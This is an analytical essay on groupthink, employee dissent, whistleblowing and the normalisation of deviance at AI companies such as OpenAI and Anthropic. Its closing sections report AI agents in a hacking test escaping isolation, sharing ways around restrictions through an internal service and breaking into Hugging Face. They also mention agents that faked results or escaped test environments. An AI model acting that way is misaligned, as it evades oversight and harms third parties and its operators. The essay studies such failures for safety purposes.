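Employees also had a financial motive for signing. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An employee who expected to receive several million dollars had a strong reason to want the old leaders back quickly, whatever she thought of them. If money was the main motive, people with many shares should have signed sooner and at higher rates than recent recruits with none to sell. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

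The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees signed for reasons of their own. Suppose 25% of staff would sign regardless of what others did, another 35% would sign once a quarter of their colleagues had, and a further 35% would sign once more than half had. The letter would end up with signatures from 95% of staff, though only 25% would have signed regardless of the others. The early resignations and Sutskever's reversal are more informative than the total, and they suggest that loyalty started the revolt and fear of collapse helped it spread. Groupthink describes the revolt poorly, because Janis's theory concerns a small group deliberating about a policy, and here hundreds of people were deciding whether to sign a letter.

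The board's own decision to fire Altman is a better candidate for groupthink. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, did not investigate fully, did not let Altman answer their concerns and did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. In Janis's terms, the group was isolated and lacked a methodical procedure, and it searched poorly for information and had no plan in case the decision failed.

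The rest of the theory fits less well. There is no sign that the four directors were especially cohesive, and Sutskever abandoned the decision within days. Their secrecy also had a purpose. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out in advance. They may have been right, but secrecy kept them from asking people who could have told them how staff and investors would react. The case therefore fits the parts of Janis's theory that have done best in tests, and can be explained without the part about cohesion.

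The directors' complaints about Altman may have been valid even though their process was closed. According to OpenAI's summary of the later review, his conduct "did not mandate removal", but the new board commissioned that review and, as Tech Brew notes, it produced no written report. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the review, which judged the old board's inquiry, was itself more thorough.

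### Anthropic's seven founders

In November 2026, just after Anthropic's stock market listing, a syndicated columnist argued in a piece carried by NDTV that the company's seven founders were in danger of groupthink. The columnist expected them to stay in "ideological lockstep" with Dario Amodei and reinforce one another's convictions, so control by seven people might not be much safer than control by one. Former employees had told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking with other staff.

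Public evidence bears on each of Janis's seven conditions, but unevenly.

| Janis's condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Documented in part: the founders all worked at OpenAI, started Anthropic together and still control it | None public |
| Little contact with outsiders | Inferred | Outside directors, a trust that elects most of the board, and some outside review of risk reports |
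| A leader who promotes an option | Inferred from Amodei's public role | Any four founders can outvote the other three |
| No methodical procedure | None public | A published safety framework and regular risk reports |
| Similar backgrounds and beliefs | Documented in part: the same former employer and shared public commitments | Different professions; Jack Clark, for example, was a journalist |
| A threat with little hope of another solution | Documented in part: the company argues that careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped | It also campaigns for an industry-wide slowdown, which is another solution |
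| Temporarily low self-esteem | Inferred: the founders build a technology they fear, which is a moral dilemma | A successful listing, and a prospectus that calls them "distinctly equipped" to guide the mission |

That phrase from the prospectus is also the best evidence for one of the eight symptoms, a belief in the group's morality. But companies write a prospectus to reassure investors, so it reveals little about what the founders tell each other. The former employees' remarks suggest pressure on dissenters, though among staff in general, not among the seven. The column gives no example of an option the founders failed to consider or a warning they explained away.

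Some of Anthropic's conduct suggests that it is not prone to groupthink. Groupthink should keep a group from re-examining the course it prefers, yet Anthropic chose to slow down in November. Employees have also voiced their fears publicly under their own names. This evidence has the same weakness as the former employees' remarks, because it concerns the company as a whole. The founders could be willing to reconsider a release date but not whether Anthropic should exist.

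Groupthink is unproven here by Janis's standard, which requires nearly all the symptoms, as well as the conditions that lead to it and the defects in decision-making that result. Selection explains the founders' agreement at least as well as groupthink does. They left OpenAI together because they already agreed about what was wrong there, and people who disagreed had no reason to go with them.

The columnist's practical worry holds even if the term "groupthink" doesn't apply, because seven people who make the same errors are little better than one. Suppose each founder has a 70% chance of judging a difficult release correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of the seven will be right about 87% of the time. If they always agree, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as Amodei alone. The calculation is the same whether they agree because of loyalty, similar careers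 or the same briefing.

Records of the founders' votes, and of what each founder thought before the discussion, would show which figure is closer to the truth. Even a few four-to-three votes would be strong evidence against the columnist. A run of unanimous votes would be harder to interpret, since seven competent people should also agree when the answer is obvious.

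## Why staff speak up, stay silent or leave

A group can consider a concern only if somebody raises it. Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and "silence" to mean having a concern but withholding it. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with a model is not silent in this sense, and complaining to a friend counts as voice only if the friend could act on the complaint, for example by delaying the release.

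Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for raising a problem. It differs from comfort. Meetings in a psychologically safe team can be unpleasant because people point out what is wrong, and a team may be comfortable only because its members never criticise each other's work. Psychological safety also differs from job security. A researcher with five job offers has little to fear from dismissal, but she may still keep quiet if her team leader mocks people who worry about unlikely dangers.

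### Why good teams can report more errors

In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but investigators detected more errors there. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and found that staff talked openly about mistakes in those with high rates and feared blame in some of the others. Edmondson concluded that investigators probably detected more errors in well-led units because nurses there were more willing to report them. The study suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covered only eight units and had no count of the errors that everyone missed.

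The same problem would affect anyone comparing AI companies by their incident reports. Suppose agents at one company misbehave 40 times in a year and staff report 80% of the cases, or 32. At another company, agents misbehave 100 times and staff report 20% of the cases, or 20. The second company looks safer because it has fewer reports, although its agents misbehaved more than twice as often.

Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at an office furniture maker. She measured psychological safety with survey questions, such as whether teammates held mistakes against each other, and people outside each team rated its work. Psychologically safe teams asked for help, discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and teams that did these things got better ratings. But success may also make a team feel safe, which a survey taken at one time can't rule out. Furniture teams find out fairly soon whether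 their work is good. A team that guards against rare disasters may never find out, so it could feel safe and talk openly but still be wrong.

### Fear, futility and the belief that nobody agrees

Employees keep quiet when they fear punishment or expect that nobody will act on their concerns. In pluralistic ignorance, each person with doubts wrongly thinks that few colleagues share them.

Suppose seven of ten reviewers think a test was too short. Each would object if she expected three colleagues to support her, but each knows of only one other doubter, so nobody objects. An anonymous poll would solve this by showing that seven reviewers have doubts. It wouldn't help much if the reviewers expected their manager to punish everyone who objected, or if they believed the launch date was final. Staff who fear punishment need protection from retaliation, and staff who think speaking up is futile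 need to see that earlier concerns changed something.

Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Irish Times) that AI workers had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". A contract that protects someone's job does not remove this fear of losing colleagues' respect.

### How each departure changes who remains

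In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a declining organisation can either leave or complain. Loyalty makes them complain for longer before they leave. Complaints carry more weight when people could leave, since managers have less reason to listen to someone who has nowhere else to go. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

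The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's staff become more alike over time, even if nobody changes their mind. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations hire applicants who fit, and those who fit badly leave.

Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a model causes serious harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 20%. Their average is 6%. If the most worried reviewer resigns, the average falls to 2.5%, which could turn a decision to delay into a decision to release. If the team decides by majority, the resignation matters less, because four of the five were already below 5%. But the team still loses the person most likely to argue for delay. The reviewer at 4% is now the most worried member and may start to feel out of place.

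After the board crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's staff changed in a way that fits the model. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left by May 2024. Four of OpenAI's best-known safety and policy staff appear not to have signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, and all four left within six months. One of them was Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI. By August, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024).

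Some of those who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, including Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Their moves lowered the average level of worry among OpenAI's staff and probably raised it among Anthropic's, without changing the number of worried people in the industry.

Some people leave AI companies for reasons other than protest. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. One of them, Fidji Simo, stepped down after a diagnosis of chronic illness. A proper test of Schneider's model would compare how quickly worried and unworried employees in similar jobs leave, but nobody has published such figures for an AI company.

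### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied or protecting their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms.

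In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked companies to drop such agreements, let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also created an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024).

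Platformer found the signatories' charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories may have had few details to give, or confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from giving any. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

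### A letter that the bosses signed, and a resignation

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed the letter Pacing the Frontier (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing it took little defiance. The letter criticises no employer, and its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic welcomed the letter and that OpenAI agreed the world might one day need to pace AI development. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

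The letter is more useful as a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An employee who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand people had signed.

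Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best.

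In a group chat, one Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing. Another wrote that Coxon had only repeated what they had all been saying. People in the chat evidently knew that they agreed, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain why most of them had not spoken publicly. Talking in the chat did not necessarily count as voice, because unless a manager was reading, the messages would not have reached anyone who could act on them.

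One person's exit encouraged others to use their voice. Afterwards, some AI workers began urging top executives to pause development, six people told The New York Times. In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage. Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives in 1970, but in a 1993 essay on the collapse of East Germany he accepted that they can reinforce each other.

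### How much leverage researchers have

That leverage comes mainly from the scarcity of top researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that public pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

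Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says it welcomes internal debate, but its policy positions ultimately depend on how fast its technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now support some regulation because they see it as inevitable and want to shape it. It is therefore unclear how much the researchers influenced the change in policy.

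### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company to preserve people's ability to read its models' written reasoning. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot see, and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

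The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. Investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who helped METR with its investigation. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

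After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that they agreed with the three about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said the researchers' use of Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the firings.

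The three say they received no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

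Wiblin thinks the explanations were probably pretexts, because they differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. But one leak inquiry can uncover different breaches by different people. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them because they had been troublesome. An investigator could test this by checking whether OpenAI also dismissed people who had broken the same rule but raised no safety concerns. OpenAI questioned other employees in the inquiry but has not published what they had done or what happened to them.

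OpenAI had made a similar decision in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety. Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that the two were fired for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

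Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more afraid to speak, because staff can't see the confidential evidence. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. Wang worries that they will not tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are parties to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the remaining staff. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from outside scrutiny, but its agreements with four independent assessors in November are evidence against this.

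### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the best recent data on people who report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. They left a field blank when they could not establish the fact, so many of their results are ranges.

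| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

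Fear and a sense of futility were about equally common, as far as one can tell from the data. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. People may exaggerate their moral motives, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what the whistleblower stood to gain.

The dataset includes only people who spoke up, which limits what it can explain. If 87% of the colleagues who kept quiet also had moral reasons to speak, moral motives would not explain who spoke up. The figures may also understate fear, because they leave out people who were too afraid to speak. People whose managers fixed the problem after the first report seldom become famous whistleblowers, so the shift towards reporting to outsiders doesn't show how often internal reports fail. Beri and Baker acknowledge this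 problem. They took notes on colleagues who stayed silent but judged the notes too imprecise to release.

AI employees also differ from most people in the sample, who were exposing fraud, safety violations or other wrongdoing. Coxon, for example, objected to something his employer was doing openly and, as far as anyone has shown, legally.

### What the law protects

Several laws protect AI employees who report certain things to certain people.

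| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, by staff who handle critical safety risks, to authorities or to people inside with power to act |
| California's general labour law | In force | Reports of suspected illegality, by any employee, to authorities or superiors |
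| US securities law | In force | Reports of suspected violations such as misleading investors |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Reports by workers inside the company or to authorities, and public disclosure in limited cases |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | In force | Reports by workers of crimes or dangers to health and safety, mainly to employers and regulators |
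| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Before Congress | Reports by current and former staff and contractors of AI security flaws, illegality or failure to respond to a specific danger |

California's frontier law might not have covered Coxon, whose job was training models rather than managing their risks. It also does not list outside researchers such as Greenblatt among the people staff may report to. But it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which could help employees who would otherwise think reporting is futile.

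Securities law is the only one of these that can make a whistleblower rich. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the penalty resulting from a tip. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower programme should pay a larger share unless its penalties are very high, because staff may give up lucrative careers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even a strong law would mostly help after an employer had retaliated, for example by compensating someone who lost her job. It could not stop colleagues from seeing her as an alarmist.

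### Healthy culture or failed channels

Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns while still working there. An admirer could take this as proof of an open culture, and a critic could take it as proof that managers had ignored their staff. Both interpretations depend on whether raising concerns internally gets results and whether staff can safely speak in public.

| | Speaking publicly is safe | Speaking publicly is dangerous |
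|---|---|---|
| **Internal concerns get results** | Occasional public dissent, few protest resignations | Quiet |
| **Internal concerns get no results** | Frequent dissent from current staff | Quiet, broken by resignations and anonymous leaks |

Staff silence could therefore mean that a company solves problems or that it frightens people. Open dissent by current employees is fairly good evidence that they expect to keep their jobs. It is weaker evidence that internal channels failed, because no single company could meet some of their demands. Coxon wanted government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and even a manager who fully agreed could not have delivered either.

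The claim that internal channels failed is stronger when someone can say what they asked for inside the company and what happened next. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that his team struggled to get computing power although the company had promised it 20% of the total. Balesni's case is less clear. His proposal reached a board member, and OpenAI's research leaders say they share its aim, but the company has not shown what it changed as a result.

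The employees who warned about unreleased models in November spoke to Axios anonymously, whereas several people had given their names in September. The October dismissals may have made them more careful, but they were also describing confidential systems, which would be a reason to stay anonymous at any company.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a rise in reported concerns could be a good sign, because it may mean that staff are more willing to speak up.

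## How unsafe practice becomes normal

Even when staff report a problem and managers listen, a company may carry on because everyone involved has come to see the problem as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a practice that breaks a safety norm because it has not yet led to disaster. The term comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

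### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose about three times as much material and still seal the joint, and each joint had a second ring behind the first. The engineers classed the damage as an acceptable risk and recorded that judgement in NASA's formal reviews.

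Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers analysed it and accepted a little more. In 1985 the first ring in a joint failed to seal, and gas damaged the ring behind it. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it before every later flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to calling the spare material a safety margin. The rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

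On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster maker, Morton Thiokol, argued against launching in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. They wanted no launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, when the boosters' O-rings had leaked badly. NASA managers pointed out that O-rings had also leaked on a much warmer day, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers' case looked weak by the standards that NASA and Thiokol had used for years. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because engineers now had to show that a flight was unsafe, when they had once had to show that it was safe.

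This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. NASA's managers had the authority to grant waivers and they wrote them down, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have found little wrong.

Groupthink doesn't describe it well either. Many teams in several organisations came to accept damaged rings over more than four years, and the engineers disagreed openly on the night before the launch. Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers like the "amoral calculator" from the first section, who knows about a danger and accepts it for gain. She concluded instead that the managers had sincerely believed the launch was safe.

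### What a clean record can rule out

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger had returned safely but, like the ten clean releases in the earlier example, they were a small sample. A risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) per flight gives a 5% chance of *n* safe flights in a row. For 24 flights, that risk is about 12%, so at 95% confidence NASA's record ruled out only higher risks. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%.

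For an AI company with 20 uneventful releases, the same formula rules out only a risk above about 14% per release. The company would need 299 to rule out a risk above 1%, and no frontier company will make that many before its models have changed drastically.

Near misses give more information about risk than a count of accidents does. Suppose 4 of a company's 20 releases had a serious fault that happened to do no harm, and that such faults normally cause harm one time in five. The company has had no accidents, but its near misses suggest a risk of about 4% per release (4/20 × 1/5).

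People often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft because of time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

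In a second task, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had already survived similar weather undamaged were more willing to drive on than those who weren't told this, though both groups were given the same odds of damage. Some in the first group may have reasonably doubted those odds. But the result fits the shuttle engineers' behaviour and suggests that a near miss can make people bolder without anyone pressuring them.

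How people describe a near miss affects what they learn from it. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss made people more cautious if it reminded them how close the harm had been. People could describe the same incident as "the agents got out, but nothing was stolen" or "the agents got out, and they could have stolen everything", but the second description is more likely to lead to a pause. None of these experiments took place inside an AI company, and the participants had little to lose.

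### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that help unsafe practice become normal and trace them through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Challenger disaster, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new plane, partly so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that later responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing down the noses of the two planes that crashed. At AI companies, evidence of this pressure is mostly indirect. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic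 Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that a spokesperson suggested this was not a "very fair" description and called the company's practices rigorous.

False assurance from past success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem in the 737 MAX had already worked in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies make a similar mistake when they lower the standard of evidence for a more capable model because its predecessor passed its tests and caused no visible harm after release.

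Structural secrecy occurs when specialised teams and layers of reporting keep information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to fixing small faults without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

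Independent oversight weakens when inspectors come to trust and depend on the company they inspect. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by the agency's own engineers. Frontier AI companies also write their own safety frameworks and decide whether they have complied with them.

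These mechanisms are common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of them in all five industries it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail. Their argument about AI rests mostly on analogy, and they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with an industry drifting towards disaster, but also with one learning under difficult conditions.

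### Whether a good safety culture is enough

Safety culture means an organisation's shared assumptions and habits about danger, such as what staff think is worth reporting and whether a doubt is enough to stop work. It differs from safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how highly their organisation prioritises safety. The term "safety culture" spread after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Scholars have long disagreed about how much a good culture can achieve.

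The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare, whereas Vaughan uses the word to describe how people have come to see a fault.

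A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to disprove Perrow's argument. They called aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants high-reliability organisations, because these had very few serious accidents despite doing dangerous, complex work. Their staff constantly looked for small failures, let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency, and had backups for critical tasks. In one well-known story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor's commander praised him in a ceremony.

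In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories. He found many more near misses than he had expected, and organisations had often played them down instead of learning from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But there had been no accidental nuclear detonation, so a defender of high reliability theory could cite the same record as support.

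AI companies lack some of the conditions that helped the organisations in Berkeley's research. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, so it can learn what normal operation looks like. A frontier company replaces its most capable model every few months. It can still copy some of those organisations' habits, especially rewarding people who report small failures and letting them stop the work.

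### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records who noticed that the isolation had failed.

| Date (2026) | Warning or event | Who knew | What OpenAI did |
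|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an internal software service as a message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | No response reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | Let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and an investigation showed that they had taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service and tightened access |
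| 7 July | No new warning | The same leaders | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | Responders, then executives | Stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

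OpenAI did not learn that it had caused the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then, OpenAI's agents had also gained control of part of its own research systems.

The people who decided to resume the tests were not the people who had seen the message board. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had traced it in June. But in early July, according to the technical report, neither its existence nor its importance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They treated the episode as a software security flaw and fixed the flaw. If they had known that agents were sharing ways to get around their restrictions, they might have asked whether the agents would find another route.

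OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the version available in early July might not have done as well. The company had also switched off the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the agents' full hacking ability.

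OpenAI published two accounts of its failure on the same day. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas in the blog post it says "should have". It also admits in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts it more bluntly, saying the technical report shows that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

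Almost everything known about who saw what comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how roughly 1,200 agents came to communicate and why about 700 of them joined the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for reform. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and they did not check its claims.

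OpenAI (2026) promised in its first disclosure that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review. This is a check on the executives, but an internal one. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Most would count as near misses only if they caused no serious harm, but together they offer far more to learn from than the few cases that made headlines.

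### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In early October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, and People Matters reports that he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge.

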